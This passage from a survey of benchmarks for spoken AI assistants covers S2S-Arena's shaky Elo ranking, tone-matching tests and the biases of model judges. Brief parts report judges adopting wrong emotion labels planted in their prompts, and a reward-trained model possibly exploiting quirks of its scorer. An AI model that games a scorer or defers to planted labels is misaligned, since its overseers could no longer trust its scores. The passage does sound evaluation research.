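Making a model talk like a person can make it worse at the task. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of answering questions aloud. The accuracy figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B on college-level science problems, and the word counts come from simpler arithmetic problems. For the ratings, three people listened to each of 20 science answers and scored it from 1 to 5.

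| How the system answers | Correct | Words per answer | Concise | Easy to understand | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks its step-by-step reasoning | 50.7% | 154 | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.08 |
| Follows an instruction to suit listeners | 45.1% | 87 | 3.02 | 3.90 | 4.03 |
| Trained to write answers for speech | 22.0% | 45 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Reasons in text while a second model rewrites it for speech | 47.3% | 44 | 4.07 | 3.87 | 4.28 |

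Training the model to answer briefly left it no room to work through the problem, and its accuracy fell by more than half. When a second model rewrote its answers instead, it kept nearly all of its accuracy and the answers were just as short. LiveAnswer, the pipeline from the VERA study, divides the work in a similar way.

Listeners noticed the difference in length, but they rated the specially trained system's overall quality about the same as that of the system that spoke its reasoning, even though the specially trained system was right less than half as often. The raters weren't asked about accuracy, and few people could check a college physics problem by ear. WavBench is right to check correctness before it rewards style, since a grade for style alone would favor pleasant-sounding answers even when they were wrong. But scores for correctness and style should still be reported separately.

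Short replies can also leave out something the user needs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four commercial systems the same account of a quarrel that ended with the user being pushed down the stairs and hitting her head. Each system answered 30 times in its text app and 30 times in its voice app. All 120 text replies told the user to get medical care. By voice, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times out of 30, GPT 21 times, and Grok 10 times.

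Three of the systems gave much shorter answers by voice. Gemini's typical reply went from 404 words to 44. Within each voice app, the replies that included the medical advice were also longer on average than those that left it out. But GPT's spoken and written replies were about equally long, and it still dropped the advice nine times, so length doesn't fully explain the omissions. The study used a single scenario. A company's voice and text apps may also run different models, so the cause could be the model or its instructions. When the researchers sent the recordings to a Gemini model through its developer interface, the typical reply was 45 words, and all 30 replies included the advice.

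## Tests that score the sound of the reply

A judge that reads only the transcript gives "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting" the same grade whether the system says it gently or flatly. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, measured how much the voice matters. A language model wrote suitable replies to recorded speakers, and four speech synthesis programs read the same replies aloud. Three expert raters then scored how well each spoken reply fitted the speaker, from 1 to 5. The best program averaged 4.47 and the worst 3.97. None of that half-point gap would show in a transcript, though some of it may come from general sound quality and not from tone.

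### The four levels of S2S-Arena

Jiang and colleagues built S2S-Arena to compare replies as recordings. Its 1,243 spoken requests fall into four levels, depending on whether the voice matters in the request, the reply, or both.

| Level | What the system must do | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer the words | A user with a headache asks what could be causing it | 81 |
| 2 | Notice something in the user's voice and choose fitting words | A child asks how to plan tomorrow if it rains, and the advice should suit a child | 329 |
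| 3 | Speak in a requested way | A user asks for a tongue twister at fast, medium and slow speeds | 475 |
| 4 | Notice something in the user's voice and reply in a fitting voice | A cheerful user asks for a message in Chinese that Mike will arrive tomorrow, and the translation should sound cheerful | 358 |

A pipeline could in principle handle levels 1 and 3, because the words contain the whole request and some speech synthesis programs accept instructions. At levels 2 and 4, part of the request is only in the sound.

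The items cover education, entertainment, social companionship and medical questions. Jiang and colleagues made 293 by hand. GPT-4o wrote the other 950 from examples, and speech synthesis programs turned them into audio, with no filtering afterwards. In a check of 100 generated items, 90 matched their intended level and 93 had the intended vocal cue, so roughly one generated item in ten may not test what it is labeled as testing.

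For the main ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all 1,001 comparisons among ten systems, using only the generated items. In a pilot, its choices had matched those of human listeners on about 83% of pairs. For each comparison, it received audio of the request and two replies and picked a winner. Its single verdict covered how well the reply followed the instruction, how expressive it was and how good the audio sounded, so a win doesn't show which of these a system did better. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-realtime tended to give more informative answers, while ByteDance's Doubao won some comparisons with a livelier, more colloquial delivery. Kimi-Audio sometimes lost to SpeechGPT, a much weaker model, because its voice sounded feeble.

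### Who won S2S-Arena?

Qwen2.5-Omni has the highest Elo rating, but it isn't clear that it was the best system. The last column of the table averages each system's win rates against its nine opponents, giving every opponent equal weight.

| System | Elo rating | Wins | Win rate | Average over nine opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,246.1 | 134 of 227 | 59.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-realtime | 1,239.2 | 140 of 213 | 65.7% | 77% |
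| Doubao | 1,231.9 | 133 of 196 | 67.9% | 81% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1,148.2 | 119 of 204 | 58.3% | 70% |
| FunAudioLLM | 1,088.3 | 128 of 251 | 51.0% | 62% |
| Kimi-Audio | 1,056.7 | 142 of 288 | 49.3% | 59% |

Doubao won more than half of its matches against every opponent, including 58% against Qwen2.5-Omni and 71% against GPT-4o-realtime. Qwen2.5-Omni also lost most of its matches against GPT-4o-realtime.

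A lower win rate doesn't by itself make a system weaker, because the systems faced different opponents. Jiang and colleagues picked pairs at random, with weights that depended on the current gap between the two ratings:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta_{ij} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the rating gap between systems $i$ and $j$, $\mu$ is a third of the largest gap between any two systems, and $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$. The weighting was meant to avoid matches between systems with similar ratings and matches with an obvious winner. At the final ratings, $\mu$ is about 190 points. A pair with that gap has a weight of 1, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Doubao, 14 points apart, have a weight of about 0.18. The highest- and lowest-rated systems would almost never meet. Systems in the middle played most often, and the top systems played mainly against them. If Qwen2.5-Omni had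 faced harder opponents than Doubao, it could have earned a higher rating with fewer wins.

But that can't explain this result. The Elo formula also works in reverse: a win rate $p$ against an opponent rated $R_B$ implies a rating of

$$R_A = R_B + 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Qwen2.5-Omni won 52% of its matches against GLM-4-Voice, which implies a rating of 1,162. Its results against the other four systems in the table imply ratings between 1,116 and 1,176. All five figures are at least 70 points below its official rating of 1,246, so no mixture of those opponents would produce it. Its results against the four weakest systems roughly fit a rating that high, but any strong system wins nearly all of those matches.

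The order of the matches is a more likely cause. Elo ratings change after each match, so two systems with identical records can end up with different ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, A goes to 1,016 and B to 984. B then gains 17.5 points for beating a higher-rated system, so B finishes at 1,001.5 and A at 998.5. Old results also fade quickly when updates can be as large as 32 points, as they are here. Between evenly matched systems, each new match removes nearly 5% of the influence of the earlier ones, so a result from 50 matches ago has about a tenth of its original effect. Qwen2.5-Omni played 227 matches, and its final rating mostly reflects the last several dozen. A good run late in the test would explain its lead, which is so small that Doubao would have finished 19 points ahead if it had beaten Qwen2.5-Omni in one more match.

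To test the ranking's reliability, Jiang and colleagues resampled the matches 1,000 times and recomputed the ratings. The average ratings kept the published order, and the rank correlation between the resampled and published rankings averaged 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. This supports the broad division into strong, middling and weak systems, but it doesn't establish which system is best, because with ten systems, completely reversing the top three still gives a correlation of 0.95. It is also unclear from the description of the check whether the resampled matches kept their original order. If they did, every run would have repeated the effect of a late winning streak, which might explain why Qwen2.5-Omni still came out ahead on average.

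These results favor Doubao for first place, but not conclusively. The published win rates don't include match counts, and a 58% rate could come from only seven wins in twelve matches. Jiang and colleagues also computed separate ratings for each subject area and each level, and GPT-4o-realtime has the highest average in both sets.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from those separate ratings that the gap between commercial and academic systems widens as the tasks get harder. But every rating starts at 1,000 and changes only through matches, and only 49 of the 950 generated items are at level 1, so the gap there may look smaller partly because there were fewer matches.

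| Level | Generated items | Gap between highest and lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 148 |
| 2 | 248 | 396 |
| 3 | 395 | 520 |
| 4 | 258 | 412 |

The gap follows the number of items exactly. It is narrower at level 4 than at level 3, although level 4 is supposed to be harder. At least part of the widening is probably an artifact of the number of matches at each level.

Comparisons within a level are more informative. At level 3, where users say what kind of voice they want, GPT-4o-realtime ranks first with a rating of 1,242. At level 4, where the model must also work out the right voice from the user's voice, it ranks fifth with 1,071, behind FunAudioLLM, a system based on speech recognition.

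Only the pilot used human judges, who gave 432 verdicts on the hand-made items. They ranked GPT-4o-realtime first and a pipeline of Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesis program second, well ahead of the open end-to-end models. They ranked LLaMA-Omni last, below SpeechGPT, but Gemini's verdicts on the generated items put LLaMA-Omni more than 200 points above SpeechGPT. Gemini's verdicts agreed with the human ranking that GPT-4o-realtime was the best system in the pilot.

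### ParaS2SBench: one sentence, two right answers

S2S-Arena's level 4 items don't come in matched pairs, so a system with an always cheerful voice would do well on the message about Mike. ParaS2SBench, the test set in *ParaS2S*, avoids this problem by using matched pairs. For example, a user might say "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" happily or angrily. A good reply shares the happy user's excitement, or sympathizes with the angry user and asks what the problem is. Other pairs contrast sincere with sarcastic speech, adults with children, and men with women.

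A language model wrote the sentences, and Yang, Tu and colleagues filtered them in three ways. They discarded a sentence if the model rated its words as favoring one of the two voices, if either voice would be odd for those words, or if the voice made no real difference to the right reply. The last test removes questions such as "Who is the president?" The set has 1,200 synthetic pairs and 1,490 real recordings, which come from acted dialogues and television and have only one voice per sentence.

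The scorer converts the recorded reply to text before grading it. Whisper transcribes the words, and an audio model called AudioReasoner describes the tone, for example as "reassuring". A text language model then receives both, along with the user's words and the true label of the user's voice, and scores the reply from 1 to 5. Yang, Tu and colleagues chose this method because audio models that graded the sound directly tended to guess the tone from the words. Miller and colleagues found that some audio models used as judges could match two replies to two recordings of the same words, but did much worse when they were given only one recording and had to pick the reply that suited it.

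Content and delivery share one score, and the guideline is unclear about the most important case, a suitable reply in a flat voice. A reply with suitable content and a voice that adds nothing gets a 4, but the guideline also lists a flat response to a sad question as an example of a 2. "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting" in a flat voice could plausibly get either score.

A system that ignores the user's voice often scores 5 on one member of a pair and 1 on the other, for an average of 3. The table gives the average scores from the automatic scorer and from ten listeners, who rated a smaller sample and did not help design the test.

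| System | Automatic scorer | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with no information about the user's voice | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.03 | 3.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4o, voice version | 3.40 | 3.56 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| Kimi-Audio trained on example replies | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Kimi-Audio trained further on the scorer's grades | 4.38 | 4.30 |
| Pipeline with the correct label for the user's voice | 4.73 | 4.92 |

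Before training, no end-to-end model scored far above the uninformed pipeline, and the best, Gemini, scored 3.55. The pipeline given the correct label beat every other system, including the trained models, so a single word such as "angry" next to the transcript is enough for a very good reply. A real pipeline would have to work out the label itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

### Using the scorer as a training reward

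Yang, Tu and colleagues then trained Kimi-Audio to earn higher scores. The full scorer was too slow, so they trained a single model to imitate its grades. For each spoken prompt, Kimi-Audio produced eight replies. The training made a reply more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below, in proportion to

$$\hat{A} = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is the reply's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. If all eight replies ignore the speaker's anger, they all get similarly low scores and the model has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained it on example replies, until it sometimes responded to the voice. With only five hours of examples, the later reward training added nothing. With 20 hours, it beat training on 100 hours of examples alone.

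The reward training raised the benchmark score from 3.96 to 4.38, almost 11%. That gain is partly circular, because the reward came from nearly the same scorer that graded the result. Listener ratings are better evidence, and they rose from 4.00 to 4.30, about 8%, so the model did learn something that people notice. The smaller gain among listeners might mean that the model also learned quirks of the scorer. Yang, Tu and colleagues suggest instead that untrained listeners are more tolerant of slightly wrong tones, though both explanations could be true.

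The reward covered only how well a reply fitted the speaker, so training on it could have reduced the model's general ability. Kimi-Audio's VoiceBench score fell sharply without a penalty for drifting from the original model, but mostly held steady with one.

### Asking for a voice

ParaS2SBench never tells the system how to speak, but most of the 1,523 spoken English and Chinese prompts in *VStyle* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2025) do. Some prompts specify a pitch, volume, speed, age or emotion. Others describe a style freely, sometimes with a change partway through the sentence. In the role-play prompts, the system gets a scene or a character and must find a suitable voice. In the empathy prompts, it must talk to an emotional user as a friend would.

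Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply in stages. A reply with the wrong content gets a 1. A reply with the right content gets a 2 if the voice misses the requested style, a 3 if it partly achieves it, and a 4 if it fully achieves it, or a 5 if the speech also sounds natural. Under this rule, unlike under ParaS2SBench's guideline, a flat delivery of the right words clearly fails.

GPT-4o Audio had the best overall score in English (4.05), and Doubao had the best in Chinese (4.10). The table shows plain averages of the English scores within each category.

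| Model | Specific features | Free descriptions | Role-play | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Doubao | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Step-Audio | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The open models mostly fail to change their voices on request. WavBench found the same, and GPT-4o Audio also had a clear lead there at producing requested voices.

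For some requests, a program can measure the result without a judge. In *StyleBench*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) used three-turn conversations in which the user first gets a neutral answer, then twice asks for the same answer in a different style, such as faster or quieter. They measured speed in syllables per minute, volume from the energy of the sound wave, and pitch from the voice's average frequency. People judged emotion, because an automatic classifier was unreliable at judging its intensity.

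Kimi-Audio changed its speed as requested after 82% of first requests and 79% of second ones, by an average of 30% and then 22%. Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded after 53% and 51%, with changes of about 8% and 7%. If success only requires a shift in the right direction, a model whose speed varied at random would also succeed about half the time. Kimi-Audio sounded angrier after 69% of first requests for anger but only 16% of second ones, apparently because the first change had used most of its range.

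*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tests whether models keep speaking in a requested style as a conversation continues. The researchers told models at the start to speak sadly, quickly, loudly or in another style throughout, and a simulated user then continued the conversation for four turns. They used classifiers to check emotion and accent, and measured volume and speed directly. For each style, they averaged the drop in success rate from the first turn across the later turns. GPT-4o mini dropped by 65 percentage points for sadness, while GPT-4o and Gemini Live dropped by 14 to 27 points for anger and sadness.

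A pipeline lost no more than 3 points on any emotion, but its synthesis program received the instruction again at every turn. The end-to-end models could still repeat the instruction when asked, and asking them to recall it helped them follow it. In Step-Audio 2 mini, the share of attention on the instruction fell from about 8% in the first turn to 0.6% in the fourth. A developer could probably get much of the pipeline's advantage by repeating the instruction to an end-to-end model behind the scenes.

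### Choosing a voice unasked

In English, all seven models tested in VStyle scored higher on empathy than on any other category. This probably doesn't mean that sounding supportive without being told to is easier than speaking slowly on request. VStyle's empathy prompts express a strong emotion and ask the model to act as a friend, and they don't control for whether the words alone reveal the emotion. A model with a warm default voice can therefore do well without detecting how the user sounds.

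Two other results support this explanation. Lin, Chiang and Lee found that most models speak in a happy or neutral tone with a North American accent unless told otherwise, and that they do best when asked for those styles. GPT-4o's voice version scored 4.8 on VStyle's English empathy prompts but only 3.4 on ParaS2SBench, where the words are neutral and one item in each synthetic pair needs a different reply. The two scales differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the same friendly voice evidently does much better on VStyle's prompts.

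*SpeechParaling-Bench* tests whether models can change their voice on request and whether they adapt it to the situation unasked. It scores each model against a fixed reference system, with 50 meaning evenly matched. On the Chinese items, where Doubao is the reference, Qwen3-Omni-Realtime scored 4.7 when users requested a particular voice, 5.8 when they asked for a change within a sentence, and 49.3 when it had to adapt unasked. The English items, with Gemini Audio as the reference, produced similar scores (6.8, 5.0 and 48.6). The unprompted score probably depends more on the words of the reply, with differences between the models' voices having little effect, since a model so poor at controlling its voice is unlikely to be nearly as good as Doubao at choosing one.

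An unprompted test also has no single right answer, because two actors could play the same scene well in different voices. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by including recordings of real people. Four models received 20 explicit style instructions and 20 role-play scenes, in which each model spoke both parts. Human raters scored the delivery from 1 to 5 and, for role-play, also judged whether the dialogue could be two people talking.

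| Speaker | Following style instructions | Role-play: style | Role-play: judged realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (recorded dialogues) | – | 4.03 | 95% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.65 | 3.39 | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 2.39 | 3.29 | 43% |
| Step-Audio | 2.30 | 2.28 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.15 | 2.40 | 29% |

When given explicit instructions, none of the models could vary its pace within a sentence, and Step-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing. GPT-4o mini Audio was more than a point behind GPT-4o Audio on these instructions but only a tenth of a point behind in role-play, so those scenes barely showed the difference in control. The human recordings averaged only 4.03 for style, so GPT-4o Audio was about two-thirds of a point behind people, although it was 1.6 points short of a perfect score. The gap with people was much wider on realism.

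## How far the judges of speech can be trusted

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the winner of all 1,001 matches in S2S-Arena and graded every reply in VStyle, so those results depend on how well its verdicts match people's. Judges agree with people most when they only have to compare written words with a known answer, and less as more of the verdict depends on sound.

### Judges that only read

VERA's text judge, GPT-4o, has a fairly easy task because every question has a known answer. It agreed with human graders on 97.8% of 1,000 answers, and Lin and colleagues' breakdown by track implies that 11 of the 22 disagreements came from 70 science answers. Agreement was 100% on mathematics, 99.2% on web questions and 98.2% on facts, but only 84.3% on science, where answers need more interpretation. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the graders on 92.9% of the same science answers, so unclear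 answers can't explain all of GPT-4o's disagreements.

Raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is when most answers are wrong, as they are on this test. A judge that marked every answer wrong would still often agree with people. If a quarter of the science answers were correct, for example, chance agreement would be 62.5%, and 84.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.58. On science, GPT-realtime trailed GPT-4o by 8.7 points, about half the judge's error rate. Errors that affected both systems equally would not create such a gap, but uneven errors could easily change its size.

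Gosai and colleagues report 93% agreement between people and the rubric judge in Audio MultiChallenge. If that rate applies to each requirement, and errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, a reply that meets all four of its requirements would pass only 75% of the time (0.93⁴). A reply that misses one would pass by mistake about 6% of the time (0.07 × 0.93³). Under these assumptions, judge errors lower pass rates, especially for the strongest systems.

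Text judges do less well when grading open-ended answers on a scale. For *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, four people graded 197 answers with the same rubric as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's grade matched the human grade exactly 50.8% of the time and came within one point 83.8% of the time. Even a one-step error can matter a lot on a coarse scale such as WavBench's, where one step separates a wrong answer from a correct but stiff one.

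### Judges that compare recordings

In the S2S-Arena pilot, 19 researchers made 432 choices between pairs of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 82.87% of these choices (kappa 0.655) and Qwen2.5-Omni with 73.15% (kappa 0.467). Jiang and colleagues also had two people independently label a tenth of the pairs, and these two agreed 83.7% of the time. Gemini therefore seems to agree with a listener about as often as another listener does. However, a tenth of 432 is only about 43 pairs, so the true rate of agreement between listeners could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 92%.

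Disagreements between listeners also make a judge look less accurate than it is. If each listener independently matches the majority view with probability $h$, two listeners agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$. Setting this to 0.837 gives $h \approx 91\%$. By the same reasoning, Gemini would match the majority view about 90% of the time, although it matches a single listener only 83% of the time.

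A bigger concern is that the pilot had many easy pairs. Listeners' ratings of its six systems ranged from 714 to 1,365, while the top three systems in the final S2S-Arena ranking are within 15 points of each other. Judges usually agree with listeners more often when the gap within a pair is larger. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), which covers written descriptions of how people speak, a panel of language models agreed with the majority of listeners on 73.3% of the pairs that the panel scored as nearly equal, and on 93.3% of the pairs with the largest gaps.

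People find close pairs hard too. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a judge of speech quality, reports how often one of three raters matches the majority: 100% when consensus is high and 66.67% when it is low. These figures are just arithmetic, since a two-to-one split always leaves one rater in three outvoted. But they show that the human agreement rate researchers use as a comparison for a judge depends largely on the mix of easy and hard pairs.

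*DRAMA-Eval* (2026) reports lower agreement. Its judge compares generated dialogue with real recordings on six qualities and may call a tie. Across those qualities, agreement ranged from 65% to 73% with individual raters and from 66% to 82% with the most common human answer. It was highest on how natural the interaction sounded. If only the judge or only the human calls a tie, the judge earns half a point, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

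### MTalk-Bench: votes and rubrics on the same dialogues

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and models judge the same conversations in two ways. Of the benchmark's 270 short English dialogues, 90 mainly test whether the system follows the meaning, 90 whether it deals with vocal cues, and 90 whether it deals with ambient sound such as an alarm or a second speaker. Native speakers recorded the user's lines, and the researchers used software to make some voices sound like children or elderly people. They tested 13 voice systems and included human-recorded replies for comparison.

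In the pairwise test, a listener hears two anonymous conversations and picks the one that better shows a named skill, such as recognizing emotion. Each vote moves a rating by at most four points. In the rubric test, the listener hears one conversation and checks seven to nine yes-or-no requirements. Some, such as staying on topic, apply to every dialogue. A language model wrote others for the particular dialogue, and people reviewed them. After removing careless work, Du and colleagues had 1,602 votes and 1,599 rubric assessments.

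Three audio judges did both tests from the recordings, while text models used transcripts with tags for sounds such as laughter. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the 14 entries matched the listeners' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Judge | Votes: meaning | Votes: vocal cues | Votes: ambient sound | Rubrics: meaning | Rubrics: vocal cues | Rubrics: ambient sound |
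|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime, recordings | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, recordings | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo, recordings | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tagged transcripts | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, tagged transcripts | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

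Du and colleagues conclude that model judges become reliable on nonverbal cues once someone writes the cues down. The rubric results support this, but the votes on vocal cues don't. With tagged transcripts, Gemini's correlation on those votes rose only from 0.56 to 0.59, and GPT-4o Realtime's fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

Even the high rubric correlations are weak evidence of how well a judge can assess a voice. The tags apparently come from the dialogue scripts, so they would show the judge that the user sighed but not how the reply sounded. The published example of a vocal-cue rubric requires the reply to acknowledge the user's worry and avoid celebratory language, and a judge can check both from the words of the reply.

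Listeners and audio judges sometimes disagree widely. In the ambient-sound votes, listeners ranked the human-recorded replies joint third among the 11 entries in the main results. GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini ranked them tenth, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo ranked them last. Across all the votes, listeners ranked Kimi-Audio ninth and Gemini ranked it second.

The listeners' vote ranking also has problems. SpeechGPT 2.0 received only 21 human votes, so its rating could hardly move from the starting value of 1,000. It ended at 989, above Moshi, which had 962 after 170 votes. Yet in the dialogues about meaning, listeners found that SpeechGPT 2.0 met 2.9% of the requirements and Moshi met 35%. A perfect judge with plenty of votes would have disagreed with this ranking, which probably explains part of the low correlations for votes.

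The human raters were not very consistent either. Du and colleagues compared each rater's vote with the winner implied by the same rater's rubric scores, and kappa was only 0.59 for people, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o Realtime. Two groups of raters, one recruited through universities and the other through a paid crowdsourcing site, gave one system average rubric scores of 45.6 and 16.7. (The system is probably AnyGPT, since the labels in that table seem to be mixed up.)

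The paper also contradicts itself. Its main text reports that models agree with people more often on rubrics for individual items than on votes, but an appendix reports the opposite.

### Order, length and misleading labels

Some judges favor a reply because of its position. In MTalk-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the reply in the top position 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. An overall rate like this can understate the bias, because a judge may choose the first position on some pairs and the second on others, regardless of which reply is there.

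Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested for position bias by presenting every pair of recordings in both orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, its answer depends on the position and not the recording. The table gives the share of pairs where this happened, followed by the share of correct answers.

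| Judge | Clean or noisy speech | Angry or neutral speech | More natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% / 98% | 17% / 92% | 42% / 69% |
| GPT-Audio | 97% / 51% | 36% / 54% | 76% / 52% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 38% / 26% | 27% / 87% | 55% / 58% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% / 50% | 10% / 95% | 87% / 53% |
| Voxtral Small | 60% / 60% | 47% / 60% | 87% / 48% |

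Listeners heard a clear difference in the naturalness pairs, with average ratings at least one point apart. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, picked the same position in both orders on 42% of them. This made it right exactly half the time on those pairs, so its overall accuracy of 69% means it was right on (0.69 − 0.21) / 0.58, or about 83%, of the others. Researchers can therefore improve a judge by running each pair in both orders and recording a tie when its choice of clip changes, although this doubles the number of judgments.

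These results come from clips joined into one recording with a tone between them. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study, AudioJudge, which found that models trained on one clip at a time choose by position when two clips are joined. Sending the clips separately doesn't reliably help. It made GPT-Audio stick to one position less often on the clean and noisy pairs (61% instead of 97%), but the model was right only 39% of the time. In matching a speaker's voice, Gemini 3 Flash stuck to one position on 17% of trials with joined clips and on all of them with separate clips.

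S2S-Arena also joined the request and both replies into one recording, and Jiang and colleagues don't report judging each pair in both orders. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the figures for Gemini 3 Flash may not apply.

Reply length may also bias model judges. Du and colleagues' data only weakly support their claim that these judges favor longer replies much more than people do. Listeners chose the longer reply 56.5% of the time, GPT-4o Realtime 57.1% and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 58.6%, and the margins of error overlap. Gemini chose it 52.0% of the time. Longer replies may be better, so judges should be compared with the human rate, and by that standard Gemini favors longer replies too little.

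Judges can also copy labels they are given. Park and colleagues gave them recordings of eight acted emotions along with a written summary of each clip. When the summary contained a wrong emotion label, supposedly from a specialist program, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 47% to 10%, and GPT-Audio's from 29% to zero. The judges that could easily tell which language a speaker was using ignored wrong language labels. Judges therefore seem to copy a label mainly when they can't check it against the audio.

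The position of a wrong label in the prompt also affects how often a judge repeats it. GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the grading instructions. This is a risk for any method that gives a judge written notes about tone, including tagged transcripts and the scorer in ParaS2S, because wrong notes will often lead to wrong grades.

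Neither Du and colleagues nor Park and colleagues varied the loudness of the recordings. Its effect is worth testing because Jiang and colleagues link some of Kimi-Audio's losses in S2S-Arena to its feeble voice. If the voice was just quiet, turning up the volume might have changed the results.

Neither study directly tested whether judges favor their own model family, but MTalk-Bench allows a rough check because two of its audio judges were also contestants. GPT-4o Realtime gave its own replies a rubric score of 77.3, and listeners gave them 77.4. In the votes, it ranked itself first and listeners ranked it fourth, but Gemini also ranked it first. Qwen-Omni-Turbo scored itself 11 points higher than listeners did, but its scores for GLM-4-Voice exceeded the listeners' by just as much, and its scores for VITA-Audio by more. These results show no clear favoritism, though two judges are too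 few to rule it out.

### How judge errors change a close ranking

Suppose listeners prefer system A to system B in 55 of 100 comparisons, and a judge disagrees with them on 17, roughly Gemini's rate in the S2S-Arena pilot. If the errors are spread evenly across the comparisons, the judge will give B about nine of the comparisons A should have won, and give A about eight that B should have won. A then wins 55 − 9 + 8 = 54 comparisons and still ranks first.

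Now suppose the judge undervalues something A does well, such as giving fuller answers. Twelve of the errors might go against A and five against B. A then wins 55 − 12 + 5 = 48 comparisons, and B ranks first. The judge agrees with listeners 83% of the time in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind of judge this is.

More comparisons would fix the problem only if the errors were evenly spread. In that case, if listeners prefer A with probability $p$ and the judge agrees with them with probability $a$, the judge prefers A with probability

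$$p' = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

The 14-point lead of Qwen2.5-Omni over Doubao in S2S-Arena corresponds to a $p$ of about 52%. With $a$ at 83%, $p'$ is about 51.3%. The margin of error would shrink to the size of the lead after about 2,300 matches between the two systems if listeners judged them, and after about 5,300 with the judge. S2S-Arena had 1,001 matches in total, spread over 45 possible pairs of systems.

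If the errors lean against A, as in the second case, extra matches only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A researcher can check for this by having people judge some of the matches between the closest systems and seeing whether the judge's errors favor one of them.

### Which qualities still need listeners

A text judge is good enough for checking answers against a known solution, though science answers should get a second judge or a human check. It is also good enough for most requirements about wording, such as whether a reply kept a user's correction. A program can measure speed, volume and pitch without a judge.

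The best evidence supports using one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the overall quality of spoken replies when the systems being compared are clearly different. That result doesn't carry over to other models, as the differences between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-Audio on the same clips show. Each new judge needs its own validation. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test set for judging vocal cues in pairs of recordings, and others like it could make this easier.

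Judging whether a reply's tone suits the speaker is harder. The automatic scorer in ParaS2S ranked eight systems in almost the same order as ten listeners did, but it received the correct label for the user's voice, and the systems' scores were far apart. Without that label, a judge has to identify the speaker's mood from the recording alone, and the best of the six judges that Park and colleagues tested did so for only 68% of the acted emotions. Miller and colleagues also argue that test sets such as S2S-Arena and ParaS2S reveal little about how audio judges use vocal cues when they choose between replies. Listeners are still needed to judge tone, naturalness, responses to background sound and systems that are nearly tied.

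A benchmark could still use a judge so that people listen to fewer pairs. The judge would compare each pair in both orders, and people would listen to the pairs where its answer changed with the order or its scores were close. They should also check a random sample of the remaining pairs, because a judge can be consistently wrong. When Qwen3-Omni Instruct compared clean and noisy speech, for example, most of its consistent answers favored the noisy clip.

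## Simulated live calls: timing, interruptions and tasks

A program can check timing from the recording, whereas judging whether a voice sounds gentle takes a listener. Building a test in which the timing can go wrong is harder, because a recorded prompt usually reaches the system as a finished turn. The system then never has to work out whether the user is done, and nobody interrupts its reply.

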